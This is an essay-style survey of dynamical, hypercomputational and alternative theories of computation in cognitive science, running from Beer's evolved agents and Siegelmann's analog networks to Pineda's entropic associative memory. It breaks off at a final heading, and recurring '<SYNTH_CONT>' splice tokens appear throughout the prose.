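The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has tried to give a detailed example of a dynamical explanation of behaviour. He starts with random networks of artificial neurons, tests them on a task, and breeds variations of the best ones over many generations. The simulated agent in Beer's *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* evolved to catch falling circles and avoid diamonds. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, called the analysis a tour de force and remarked that such behaviour seems at first to call for the traditional method of breaking a problem into parts.

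A creature that Beer analysed with Phattanasri and Chiel in 2007 also learns. It encounters two smells and two foods, one edible and one not. One smell predicts the edible food, but from time to time the smells swap roles without warning. The creature has to open its mouth for the edible food and keep it shut for the other. The simplest creatures that managed this had three neurons, and the connections between them did not change during their lives, so they could not have learned by adjusting weights.

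Some explanations of the mind without computation use attractors, which are states that a system tends to move towards. For example, one neuron's activity y might change at the rate −y + 10/(1 + e^(5 − y)). It then settles at about 0.07 if it starts below 5, and at about 9.93 if it starts above 5. If a brief signal pushes y from below 5 to above 5, y stays high after the signal ends, so the neuron stores a memory of the signal without anyone having written a symbol.

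The creature has three neurons, so its state is a point in a three-dimensional space. The researchers first held each input fixed and found where the point would settle. Then they let the creature behave normally and recorded the point at the end of every smell and every reward or punishment. The points fell into separate clusters. While the first smell predicted edible food, the point cycled through one set of clusters, and the mouth opened at the right times. After a swap, the creature ate something inedible, and the punishment pushed the point into a different region. From there the same smell led to the opposite response, so the creature's learning was just a change in the point's position.

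This is a good explanation, and it doesn't start from symbols or instructions. Yet the researchers also drew the clusters as a table of states, with arrows for each smell and reward, and concluded that the circuit worked by implementing that table. A Turing machine is controlled by the same sort of table, but it also has a tape. A dynamicist can object that the researchers chose when to look and that the point moved smoothly in between. But voltages in a chip also change smoothly, and engineers ignore them between ticks of the clock.

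Mitchell had argued in *Theories of structure versus theories of change* that a full account of cognition will need both kinds of description, and that the real task is to understand how information-processing structures emerge in dynamical systems. Beer's creature is a small example of such a structure emerging.

The importance of the body also varies from case to case. In another of Beer's tasks, a creature sees two falling objects in turn and must catch the second only if it is the smaller. *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems*, a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences, reports that some creatures evolved strongly embodied strategies and others largely disembodied ones. For instance, a creature can store the first object's size in the position of its body or in its neurons. We might not be able to tell which it does from its behaviour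 alone.

### Rosen's claim that organisms cannot be simulated

In *Life Itself* (1991), the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen disputed the assumption behind all of this, that a computer can model an organism well. A cell uses catalysts called enzymes to turn food into what it needs. Enzymes wear out, so something has to replace them, and whatever replaces them wears out as well. Rosen concluded that an organism must produce all its own catalysts, a property he called being "closed to efficient causation", whereas a machine depends on someone outside to build and repair it. He argued that a program could not capture this circular dependence, because each part would be defined in terms of the others and the program would have nowhere to begin.

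Circular definitions are less troublesome in computing than Rosen thought, because a program can take a program as its input. In 2006 Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues reduced Rosen's loop to the equation f(f) = f, in which a function applied to itself produces itself. The function that returns whatever it receives satisfies this trivially. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed the loop in the lambda calculus, which Church had used in 1936 and which computes exactly the same functions as Turing machines. Gabriel Piedrafita and colleagues then simulated a small chemical network that makes its own catalysts. The network sustained itself even as the catalysts decayed if it began with enough of them, and died out if it didn't.

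Rosen's defenders, notably Aloysius Louie, deny that computable models of this sort have the closure Rosen meant. They could still be right that some feature of living cells can't be simulated, but the circularity by itself doesn't show it. A computer running such a model needs a technician to repair it, but this is also irrelevant. The model has to describe a self-repairing cell but doesn't have to repair itself, just as the astronomer's program doesn't have to have the mass of the Earth.

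### Centaur

A computer model called Centaur predicts people's choices well but leaves open how they think. Marcel Binz and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2025. They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices, and wrote each experiment out as text. They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict what each person did next.

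Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose data they had left out of the training. It gave these people's choices a geometric mean probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks and 56% for Llama without the extra training. Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments they compared. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and in some kinds of task that were not in the training data.

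Critics deny that the Centaur model explains anything about cognition. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people recall about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the questions in some tasks with an instruction to choose option A. Centaur often still chose the correct answer to the original question, so it apparently relied more on patterns in the answers than on understanding the task.

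These are strong objections to calling Centaur a model of how the mind works, but someone who has given up the computing paradigm doesn't need to call it that. They can use Centaur just for prediction, as weather forecasters use computers that don't work like the weather. Its predictions would still need to hold in unusual conditions, and the critics' tests suggest that they don't.

Binz and colleagues used Centaur more convincingly as a guide to better theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability. Centaur predicted their choices better than a simple theory of how they combined the ratings. The researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and revised the theory to cover them. The resulting explanation was a short, readable rule that predicted choices about as well as Centaur. Centaur can't show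 whether people carry out such a rule or merely behave as if they did.

### What the choice gains and costs

Dynamical theories have had successes with people as well as simulated creatures. If an experimenter hides a toy several times at place A and then, in full view, at place B, infants of about nine months often still reach for A. Jean Piaget thought they had not fully grasped that objects exist independently of their own actions. Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and colleagues attributed the mistake to memories of earlier reaches, which pull the next reach toward A. As they predicted, the mistake depended on the body. Infants made it even with no toy hidden, and made it less often if someone stood them up before the last trial or changed the weight of their arms. A theory that mentioned only the infant's beliefs about objects would not have led researchers to test the effects of posture or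 arm weight.

The drawback is clearest in a model of finger movements by Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz (1985). If you wag both index fingers in alternation and gradually speed up, they suddenly switch to moving symmetrically. The model describes the fingers' relative position in the cycle, φ, by the equation dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ. Alternation corresponds to φ = 180°. Small deviations from it grow at the rate a − 4b, so alternation is stable only while b is more than a quarter of a. Speeding up lowers b relative to a, and the fingers switch when b falls to a quarter of a. The model correctly predicts that the movements will become more erratic just before the switch, but a and b are not parts of the nervous system, and the equation doesn't show which parts produce the switch.

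Bechtel argues that some dynamical models explain behaviour by showing that it follows a law, while most cognitive science explains by identifying components and what each one does. He regards the two as complementary. Even the centrifugal governor has a spindle, a valve and a linkage, and someone who knew only its equations would not know how to repair it.

Pineda objects that approaches without computation leave out the question of what engine causes thought. Their defenders answer that the question is mistaken, like asking what engine calculates the Earth's orbit. This answer is reasonable if "engine" means a program. But a brain, unlike a solar system, has parts that do different jobs, and damage to one part can take away a person's speech while sparing their sense of direction. We still have to explain what the parts do, and if the best explanation is that some of them transform signals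 according to rules, then that explanation involves computation, even if we call it something else.

### Language and step-by-step reasoning

Coupling works best as an explanation when the thing someone is dealing with is present. A person planning next summer's wedding can't adjust to the guests' movements, because they haven't happened yet. Bechtel cites Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio's view that such planning is "representation hungry". Dynamicists can accept this, since attractors can represent absent things, as they did for Beer's creature. It is harder to settle whether people sometimes combine such representations by following rules.

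Speech that appears to follow rules is weak evidence that the mind stores those rules. Children who say "goed" instead of "went" seem to be applying a rule for the past tense, but in 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that made similar mistakes without storing any such rule. Jeffrey Elman's networks of the early 1990s learned to predict that a plural verb follows "boys who chase the dog", although the nearest noun is singular. They could do this because the word "boys" changed the network's state, and the change lasted through the clause. Modern language models also produce grammatical sentences without being given explicit rules, on a much larger scale. All these systems run on computers, however, so their success is evidence against explicit rules of grammar but not against computation.

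*The emergence of systematicity in minimally cognitive agents* (2013) suggests a way to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that systematic thought needs a mental language. It locates systematic behaviour in creatures without language, and treats their engagement with their surroundings as coming before adult human intellect, both in evolution and in each person's development. Systematicity may begin with such engagement, but this doesn't yet explain how an adult who has just learned the word "blicket" can immediately use it in any sentence that has room for a noun.

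Arithmetic is the hardest case for anyone who wants to explain the mind without any computation. In the late 1970s John Seely Brown and Richard Burton studied thousands of children's wrong answers in subtraction. Some children always take the smaller digit in a column from the larger, so they work out 52 − 17 as 45 and 83 − 26 as 63. Once we know the faulty step, we can easily predict their mistakes, and a teacher can correct them by changing that step. The children can often recite the steps. This evidence of rule-following is stronger than a child's saying "goed" for "went", because it shows how the child reached each answer.

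An enactivist could reply that the procedure belongs to a cultural practice involving marks on paper, and that the brain contributes only perception and skilled movement. This reply has some merit, since Turing's clerk kept most of the work on paper and needed only a limited number of states of mind. But the clerk still had to respond to each symbol according to the rules, and the clerk and the paper together carried out a computation. A theory on which nobody ever computes therefore implies that the people employed as computers in 1936 did not compute.

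## Analog, interactive and hypercomputing machines

If children who make systematic mistakes in subtraction are following a faulty procedure, then some human thinking is computation. The Turing machine could still be a poor model of the rest. Pineda's second choice is therefore to keep the computing paradigm but extend the machine. Theorists have proposed many extensions, and we can ask the same questions about each:

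- Does it compute any function that no Turing machine can?
- Does it work by a different process?
- Is there evidence that brains work that way?

The boldest proposals are for hypercomputers, machines that would compute functions no Turing machine can.

### Oracles and accelerating machines

Turing himself described a hypercomputer, the oracle machine, in a dissertation published in 1939. It is a Turing machine with one extra operation that lets it consult an oracle. The machine writes a question on its tape between two marker symbols and enters a special state. The oracle then puts it into one of two other states, which stand for "yes" and "no". The answers are the values of some uncomputable function, such as the halting function.

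A Turing machine with a halting oracle could determine whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It would write a program that checks the even numbers in order and halts at the first one that is not such a sum, then use the oracle to determine whether that program halts. The machine could not solve the halting problem for machines with the same oracle, because the proof that Turing machines cannot solve their own halting problem applies to these machines too. Turing used oracles to compare unsolvable problems. He did not explain how an oracle would work, saying only that it "cannot be a machine".

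An accelerating machine would get the same answers by doing each step in half the time of the one before. If its first step takes a microsecond, infinitely many steps take two microseconds. The machine simulates a program and writes a 1 in a chosen cell if the program halts. If the cell is still blank after two microseconds, the program never halts.

Cockshott and Michaelson (2007), in *Are there new models of computation*, object that signals have to travel between the parts of an accelerating machine. Light covers 300 metres in a microsecond, but if a one-microsecond step were halved 42 times, light would cover less than the width of an atom in one step. Neurons take milliseconds to fire and show no sign of speeding up in this way.

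### Exact measurement

Copeland imagines a machine that stores numbers as amounts of electric charge and adds them by combining the charges. To test whether two numbers x and y are equal, it combines x with −y and prints 1 if no charge remains, and 0 otherwise. No Turing machine can do this in general, even when it has programs that generate the digits of x and y. It could compare the digits one by one and would eventually find any difference, but if the numbers were equal it would never stop.

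Being able to tell whether any two real numbers x and y are equal would solve the halting problem. Let x be 0, and let the nth binary digit of y after the point be 1 if a certain program halts at step n, and 0 otherwise. We can find any digit of y by running the program for that many steps. If the program halts at step 4, y is 0.0001 in binary, and if it never halts, y is 0. So the program runs forever exactly when x equals y.

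Real charge comes in units the size of an electron's charge, but Copeland uses "charge" only as a label for an imaginary quantity that varies continuously. Cockshott and Michaelson doubt that any physical quantity could play this role, because quantum theory limits how accurately a physical system can represent a number. A coulomb is the charge of about 6 × 10¹⁸ electrons, enough to represent 62 binary digits. If a coulomb represented the number 1, a program that halted at step 63 would leave less than one electron's charge, so the machine could not distinguish it from a program that never halts.

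### Networks with real-valued weights

Recurrent neural networks look more like brains. Siegelmann and Sontag (1993), in *Analog computation Via Neural Networks*, studied networks with a fixed number of neurons that all update together:

xᵢ(t + 1) = σ(Σ aᵢⱼxⱼ(t) + Σ bᵢⱼuⱼ(t) + cᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the activity of neuron i, each u is an input, and a, b and c are fixed weights. The function σ turns negative numbers into 0 and numbers above 1 into 1, and leaves the rest unchanged.

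If every weight is a ratio of whole numbers, these networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, gives the size of a universal network as 886 neurons. So few neurons can replace an unlimited tape because a single activity level can hold a whole string in its digits. Suppose one neuron's activity records the symbols to the left of the head, nearest first, and another's records the rest. To move the head one cell to the right when the second neuron is at 0.1011, the network removes the leading 1, leaving 0.011, and puts that 1 at the front of the first neuron's digits.

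Siegelmann and Sontag then allowed weights to be any real numbers, including those whose digits follow no computable rule. With enough time, such networks can answer every yes-or-no question about finite strings, including the halting problem. Suppose we number all programs and let an input of n strokes stand for the question of whether program n halts on a blank tape. One weight could have the answers as its digits, in order, and the network would only have to read the nth digit.

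For other problems, the weight encodes a circuit for each length of input, and the network finds and simulates the right one. Some problems need circuits that grow exponentially, so the network needs exponential time to solve them. Siegelmann and Sontag thought it unlikely that even these networks could solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time.

Siegelmann defends real weights by comparing them to physical constants. The planets move according to the exact strength of gravity and their exact masses, whether or not anyone can measure them. But a planet's mass changes as it gathers dust, and the connections between neurons change far more. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues used the sizes of synapses in a rat's brain to estimate that a synapse has about 26 distinguishable strengths. That is less than five bits of information, enough to store the answers for four programs.

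### What noise does

Siegelmann and Sontag proved that the first q steps of such a computation need only a number of digits proportional to q. Siegelmann considers this a weak kind of robustness, because small enough errors do no harm. But the errors have to get smaller as the computation gets longer. If each step needs one more binary digit, a hundred steps require an accuracy of about one part in 10³⁰.

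In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied networks in which noise slightly disturbs the state at every step. They required only that the network give the right answer with a probability that exceeds one half by some fixed margin. Under mild assumptions about the noise, they proved that such a network can do no more than a finite automaton, which has no tape. For example, it cannot check whether the brackets in a formula match if they can be nested to any depth. This holds for any real weights, however long the network runs. Roughly, noise makes neighbouring states impossible to tell apart reliably, so a bounded range of activity contains only finitely many usable states.

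Maass and Sontag show in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions* that networks with ordinary bell-curve noise can do even less. Such networks can't reliably track whether a series of 1s and 0s of unlimited length contains an odd or even number of 1s, because every step carries some chance of flipping the stored answer.

These theorems undermine the main reason for thinking that continuous quantities let brains compute more than Turing machines can. They don't show that brains can compute less than laptops, which also have finite memories and imperfect parts.

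Copeland replies to arguments from noise that even if some Turing machine can simulate the system at each level of noise, there may be no routine for finding the right machine as the noise gets smaller. If the noise varied without any lower limit, a single Turing machine might not be able to simulate the system. This is logically possible, but nobody has found neurons whose noise sometimes falls arbitrarily low.

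Siegelmann also shows that one kind of randomness can add computing power. If a network whose weights are ordinary fractions can toss a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number, it can estimate that number's digits by counting heads. But estimating 20 binary digits would take about 4²⁰ tosses, or a trillion. At 100 tosses a second, this would take nearly 350 years, and the coin's bias must not change by even one part in a million during that time.

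### Davis's objection

The logician Martin Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, thought it misleading to say that Siegelmann's networks go beyond Turing's limit. José Félix Costa had defended the networks by pointing out that their inputs are ordinary finite strings. Davis's answer was that the weights are in effect inputs too, so "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". This seems right, because a Turing machine would do just as well if its tape held the infinite list of answers stored in the weights, and where that list came from is left unexplained.

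The objection also applies to networks that learn. Cabessa and Siegelmann (2014), in *The Super-Turing Computational Power of Plastic Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the connections change while the network runs, and found that this makes the network more powerful than a Turing machine even if every weight is a fraction. But if the changes followed a computable rule, a Turing machine could carry them out too, so the extra power comes from an uncomputable pattern of changes. A theory of the brain would have to explain what produces that pattern.

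Davis's objection does not apply to every hypercomputer. A Turing machine cannot carry out Copeland's comparison of x and y even when both numbers are computable, and an accelerating machine needs no uncomputable information either. But the comparison requires perfect measurement, and the accelerating machine requires unlimited speed.

### Copeland's case for keeping the possibility open

Copeland treats the limits of machines as a question for physics, and argues that nothing we know rules out machines more powerful than Turing's or shows that the brain isn't such a machine. A Turing machine could reproduce any finite device's behaviour from a stored table, but Copeland replies that we might still understand some finite device best as a limited oracle machine, just as we describe a laptop as a universal machine with limited memory.

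*Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes an objection by Konstantine Arkoudas, who thinks treating computability as a matter for physics is a category mistake. In his view, computing involves interpretation, which is not a concept in physics. But if a box lit up for exactly those programs that halt, physics would determine when the light came on, even though people would have to interpret it.

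A more serious objection is that the proposed designs conflict with known physics. *Practical intractability* (2012) argues that the goals of hypercomputation are vague, and that attempts to make them precise lead to physical impossibilities under current theories. Future physics might be different, but even an uncomputable process might be useless for computing, as *Hypercomputation* (2002), a work sympathetic to such machines, acknowledges. For instance, if radioactive decay is truly random, an endless record of it would almost certainly be uncomputable, but we could not use it to determine which programs halt.

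Copeland also argues that the Chinese room argument doesn't apply to a brain that is a hypercomputer, because the argument requires Searle to follow the program by hand, and nobody can carry out an oracle's operations by hand. Copeland is right about the original argument, but Searle could take the oracle into the room as a sealed box, use it to look up whether any program halts, and still not understand Chinese.

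### Interactive machines

The computer scientist Peter Wegner (1997) argued that the Turing machine's main limitation is that it accepts no new input between starting and finishing. His "interaction machine" can receive inputs and send outputs while it runs. He claimed that no Turing machine could match it, because an outside agent can always add to any finite input written on the tape.

In one of Wegner's examples, someone who knows nothing about chess plays two masters at once by copying each master's moves onto the other's board. If the copier loses one game, they win the other. Wegner inferred that even a machine that only repeats its input has richer behaviour than a Turing machine.

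The example shows how a simple agent can use skill in its surroundings, but the copier computes nothing difficult. At any moment an interaction machine has received only finitely many inputs, and an ordinary program can compute the next reply from them. For example, a bank's computer can't work out your balance from your request alone, but if it has a record that you started with nothing, deposited 50 euros and withdrew 20, it can calculate that you have 30. If the outside agent supplies answers to uncomputable questions, the interaction machine can repeat them, but then Davis's objection applies again.

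Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, replied that Wegner meant something different by "computability" from what Church and Turing meant. Cockshott and Michaelson set a stricter test, in which a rival to the Turing machine must solve a problem that Turing machines provably can't, and must be possible to build. Wegner's reservation systems and robots can be built, but they don't solve such a problem.

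Despite these replies, *Turing or Cantor* (Eberbach, 2026) still lists interaction machines among those more powerful than Turing machines, along with the "choice machines" that Turing mentioned in 1936. A choice machine stops at certain points and waits for a person to decide what it does next. The person may make choices that no program would, but this doesn't show that the machine computes them.

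Brains certainly interact with the world while they work, so Wegner's proposal has better evidence than the others. Psychologists should therefore not attribute everything a person achieves to processes in the head. But phones and cash machines are interactive too, so a defender of the Turing machine can accept all this by letting the machine receive symbols during the computation.

### Quantum computers

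Quantum computers work differently from Turing machines but compute no functions that Turing machines can't. Their basic units, called qubits, can each be in a combination of 0 and 1. Describing n qubits generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, which determine the probability of each result. A quantum program makes the amplitudes of wrong answers largely cancel while those of right answers add up.

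A Turing machine can calculate a quantum computer's output probabilities by adding up the contributions of every possible path through the program. This may take a very long time, since 50 qubits already have about 10¹⁵ amplitudes. But because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, a quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem either.

Quantum computers differ from Turing machines in how quickly they can solve some problems. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum method for searching an unordered list. To find one marked item among a million, it needs about 785 queries, whereas an ordinary computer needs half a million on average. If brains did this, a Turing machine would be a poor model of how long their searches take. Nobody has shown that they do, and the quantum effects reported in microtubules last too briefly for the theories that rely on them.

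### Neither digital nor analog

In 2013 Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued that the brain computes in its own way, without claiming that it computes anything a Turing machine can't. They start from the mechanistic account of computing described earlier, and stress that the rule must not depend on what the states are made of. This condition excludes digestion, which requires particular chemicals. They argue that neurons meet it because their electrical spikes matter mainly for how often and when they occur, and other materials could carry the same patterns.

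An analog computer works with quantities that vary continuously, such as voltages. A digital computer transforms strings, in which each symbol has a definite type and place. Neural spikes don't vary continuously, because a neuron either fires or doesn't, but they aren't digits either. McCulloch and Pitts obtained digits from neurons by dividing time into equal steps and writing 1 if a neuron fired during a step and 0 if it didn't.

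Piccinini and Bahar object that neuroscientists have found no such time steps in the brain. Suppose a neuron fires at 4, 12 and 18 milliseconds. We divide the record into ten-millisecond steps and write 1 for a step with a spike and 0 for a step without one. If the steps start at zero, the first three give 110. If they start five milliseconds earlier, the first three give 111. The spikes give us no reason to prefer either result, and both lose timing that other neurons may respond to.

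This is a good argument against treating every spike as a digit, but it depends on current evidence about the neural code. Someone who examined a computer chip without knowing about its clock would also see voltages rising and falling smoothly. Brains might have a digital code that nobody has recognised, perhaps involving groups of neurons. Piccinini and Bahar also say more about what neural computation isn't than about how it works.

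The barn owl gives a clearer idea of how analog computing might work in a brain. An owl locates a mouse partly by the tiny difference in when a sound reaches each ear. In 1990 Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi described a circuit in the owl's brainstem in which nerve fibres of different lengths delay the signals from each ear. The neurons there respond most strongly when signals from both ears arrive together. If a sound reaches the left ear 100 microseconds early, the signals arrive together at a neuron where the left ear's signal is delayed 100 microseconds longer than the right's. The position of the most active neurons therefore indicates where the sound came from.

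The owl's circuit effectively subtracts one time from another. A Turing machine could easily do this too, but we would first have to write the two times on its tape as symbols, whereas the circuit uses time itself.

### Computing with whatever physics offers

Engineers have practical reasons to want a theory of such devices. Jaeger, Noheda and van der Wiel (2023), in *Toward a formal theory for computing machines*, point out that when a digital computer simulates a neural network, updating the effect of one connection takes hundreds of transistor switches. A memristor, a component whose resistance depends on past currents, can do the equivalent with a single voltage pulse. But engineers have no general theory of which computations a given material can perform.

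Jaeger and colleagues distinguish algorithmic computing, which transforms symbols in steps, from cybernetic computing, which continuously turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A person planning a journey does something like algorithmic computing, while walking to the refrigerator mostly requires cybernetic computing. Jaeger and colleagues accept that a Turing machine can simulate any physical system whose equations we know. This is more than mathematicians have established, given Pour-El and Richards's wave, but it shows that they are not proposing a hypercomputer.

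The basic parts of fluent computing theory are "observers". An observer responds to something with a level of activity that varies over time, as a thermometer or a visual neuron does. It can have a memory, and several observers can combine into a larger one, which influences its parts. The theory describes a machine at several levels, from physical signals up to the task it performs. Programmers also describe ordinary software at several levels, but in fluent computing every level describes processes that unfold over time.

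One of their examples is the governor of a steam engine, which van Gelder had used to illustrate control without computing. At the highest level, they suggest the rule dp/dt = K(d − s), where p is the valve setting, d the desired speed, s the actual speed and K a constant. Under this rule, the valve stops moving only when the speed is exactly right. But Watt's governor lets the engine run slightly slower under a heavier load. A high-level description can therefore be wrong even for a simple device, and the theory needs a way to detect such errors.

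The example also shows that whether a system computes depends on how we define "computing". Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, define physical computing as using a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. A governor that only controls an engine doesn't meet this definition, and a brain that only controls a body may not either. Jaeger and colleagues use a broader definition, but if anything that responds to its surroundings is an observer, their theory doesn't explain what is special about minds. In the University of Groningen's *new computing hardware needs a theoretical basis* (2023), Jaeger describes the theory as a first attempt.

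### Whether a new process would change the explanations

Cognitive scientists want to know how people do things as well as what they do, so a different process could matter to them even if it computed no new functions. In 1967 Robert Moyer and Thomas Landauer asked people which of two digits was larger. People took longer when the digits were close, such as 5 and 6, than when they were far apart, such as 2 and 9. We would expect this if the brain represented numbers as noisy quantities, since nearby quantities overlap more and take longer to tell apart. If the brain looked up the answer in a table, every pair would take about the same time.

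A defender of the Turing machine can correctly reply that a program can also represent noisy quantities, and would also be slower with digits that are close in value. But the program would explain the delay only because it imitates graded, noisy quantities, not because it runs on a Turing machine. Psychologists need an extended theory of computing to give a good account of such quantities and of timing, which the standard theory leaves out.

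Some philosophers would prefer to give this account without saying that the brain computes. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, which defends the 2025 book *The Idealized Mind*, accepts computer models of the brain but finds it problematic to claim that neural systems literally compute. But the delays and the neurons that respond to simultaneous signals explain how the owl locates the mouse, whether or not we call the process computing.

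Pineda's complaint about interpretation is harder to answer in this way. The active neurons in the owl's brainstem indicate where a sound came from, and the owl turns its head in that direction. If reliable causes and useful effects are enough for meaning, this activity means something to the owl, but a digital robot that located sounds and turned towards them could meet the same condition. If meaning requires something more, replacing symbols with spikes or continuous signals does not provide it.

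## Relational-indeterminate computing

Pineda's extension of the Turing machine keeps discrete symbols but adds chance and overlapping storage. He and his colleagues have used it to build a computer memory for handwriting, speech sounds and pictures, so we can test it, unlike a hypercomputer.

A function gives each argument at most one value, such as a person's birthday, but a relation can give it several, such as a person's children. Pineda (2020), in *Entropy, Computing and Rationality*, made relations the basic objects of computing and defined evaluating a relation as choosing one of an argument's values at random. He wanted an alternative to machines whose every step is predetermined because he thinks they can't really make decisions.

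### Three operations on a table

Suppose we describe drawings by four features, a₁ to a₄, and grade each feature from 1 to 5. We want to store four drawings, with the grades 2-1-1-3, 2-1-2-3, 2-4-3-3 and 2-4-4-3. In Pineda's "table computing", we put them all in one table, with a column for each feature and a row for each grade:

| Grade | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | | | | |
| 4 | | ● | ● | |
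| 3 | | | ● | ● |
| 2 | ● | | ● | |
| 1 | | ● | ● | |

*Abstraction* stores a drawing by marking its cells and leaving earlier marks in place. Mathematically, it forms the union of two relations.

*Containment* recognises a drawing by checking whether the table has a mark in every cell the drawing uses. The table accepts 2-4-1-3, although we never stored it, and rejects 2-5-1-3, because no stored drawing had a grade of 5 for a₂. With suitable hardware, a machine could check all the cells at once, without searching through a list of drawings.

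*Reduction* retrieves a drawing. The machine starts from a cue, and if the table accepts it, the machine picks a marked grade in each column at random, favouring grades near the cue's. In the team's experiments with letters, it could choose only from the unbroken run of marks around the cue's grade. With the cue 2-1-2-3, a₁ and a₄ can't change because they have only one mark each. a₂ can't change either, because a gap separates its mark at grade 1 from its mark at grade 4. But a₃ can have any grade from 1 to 4, most often 2. The machine might return the cue itself, the stored drawing 2-1-1-3, or 2-1-4-3, which nobody stored.

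### Entropy and overlap

Pineda measures how indeterminate a table is by its computational entropy:

e = −(1/n) Σ log₂(1/μᵢ)

Here n is the number of arguments and μᵢ is the number of values that argument i has. An argument with no value counts as having one. The columns above have 1, 2, 4 and 1 marks, so the entropy is (0 + 1 + 2 + 0) / 4 = 0.75. The table contains 2ᵉⁿ = 2³ = 8 functions, which matches the product of the numbers of marks, 1 × 2 × 4 × 1 = 8.

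We stored only four of these eight functions. The other four appeared because the drawings overlap. The mark in column a₁ belongs to all eight functions, and each mark in column a₃ belongs to two. Pineda considers the extra functions an advantage, since they let the memory recognise things that resemble what it has stored.

However, the table doesn't record which grades occurred together. In the stored drawings, a₂ was 1 only when a₃ was 1 or 2, but we can't tell this from the table. The loss matters more for thoughts than for drawings. Suppose one column records who loves and another records who is loved. If we store "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", the table also contains "John loves John" and "Mary loves Mary". A memory for who did what to whom would need additional structure.

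### Remembering handwriting

In *An entropic associative memory*, Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021) tested the system on a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. One neural network turned each 784-pixel image into 64 features, and another turned features back into an image. The team used 57% of the images to train the networks, 33% to fill the memory and 10% to test it, and repeated the experiment ten times, dividing the images differently each time. Each digit had its own table, with 64 columns and between 1 and 512 rows.

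A table's precision is the share of the images it accepts that show its digit. Its recall is the share of all images of that digit that it accepts. With one row, every image looks the same, so each table accepted everything, with 100% recall and 10% precision. Precision became satisfactory at 32 rows. With too many rows, recall fell, because a new image of a 7 rarely matched the marks left by earlier ones. A programming bug made some of the original results wrong. Pineda, Fuentes and Morales (2021), in *Author Correction*, replaced them and changed their description of recall from "very high" to "high".

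The team then kept the tables at 32 rows and varied the share of the images stored in them. With 1% of the images, entropy and recall were low, but nearly everything a table accepted was the right digit. As more images were stored, recall rose quickly and precision fell slightly. The memory could also reject a cue, such as an 8 that looked like the Greek letter gamma. Without the memory, the two networks always produced an image, even when the input was unrecognizable.

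*Entropic Associative Memory for Manuscript Symbols* (Morales, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiment to letters. It used 36 tables, one for each digit and letter, with the capital and lower-case forms of a letter sharing a table. In tables of 64 rows, precision and recall were about equal when the entropy was about 4.5, out of a possible 6. When less was stored, the memory rejected many cues, but the letters it retrieved were close copies of the cue. Storing more led it to accept more cues but made the retrieved letters less accurate.

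Pineda calls this the entropy trade-off and holds that a memory works well only when its entropy is neither too low nor too high. But a table's behavior also depends on its size. A table with one row and a large table holding a single drawing both have zero entropy, yet the first accepts everything and the second accepts almost nothing.

Morales and colleagues also hid half of each letter. The memory then rejected most cues, because even one wrong feature out of 64 made it reject a cue. When they allowed up to three wrong features, it accepted more cues but more often produced the wrong letter. In the similar test with digits, the memory could return a 2, a 6 or perhaps a 4 for a half-hidden 2.

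### How good a memory is it?

Morales and colleagues compared their memory with a neural memory designed by Dmitry Krotov and John Hopfield. Theirs had a precision of 0.887 and a recall of 0.836, and Krotov and Hopfield's had a precision of 0.781. It is fairer to compare the recall of 0.836 with the precision of 0.781, because Krotov and Hopfield's memory can't reject difficult cues. Morales and colleagues' memory also received features from a network trained on labelled letters, and they don't mention giving the other memory such features. An ordinary classifier using the same features was right 90% of the time, so much of their memory's accuracy seems to come from the network. The team concluded that an associative memory isn't the best tool for classification.

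They also say that one table contained 22.62⁶⁴ functions, or about 5 × 10⁸⁶, after they had stored an average of 772 symbols in it. This is the number of patterns the table would accept, not the amount of information it stores. The table has 4,096 cells, each either marked or empty, so it can hold at most 4,096 bits. Listing the 772 symbols separately would take 296,448 bits, so most of the information about individual symbols must be lost. The table is still selective, because it would accept only about one in 10²⁹ random patterns.

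Pineda also compares how his memory and Hopfield networks retrieve patterns. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) explains that in Hopfield's 1982 network and its successors, stored memories are states with low "energy". A damaged or partial cue starts the network in some other state, and the network moves to lower-energy states until it settles. Pineda says that such memories can only reproduce what someone stored, whereas his always constructs something. But these networks can also settle in states that nobody stored. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) calls some of these states "emergent memories" and compares them to language models' false statements. Morales and colleagues acknowledge that neural memories have extra states, but say that researchers treat them as errors. The two kinds of memory therefore differ less in whether they produce new patterns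 than in whether their designers want them to.

Pineda and colleagues also say that the halting problem prevents anyone from knowing in advance whether a neural memory will settle. This is not true of Hopfield's original network. If its connections are symmetric and its units update one at a time, its energy never rises, and it always reaches a stable state.

### Later versions

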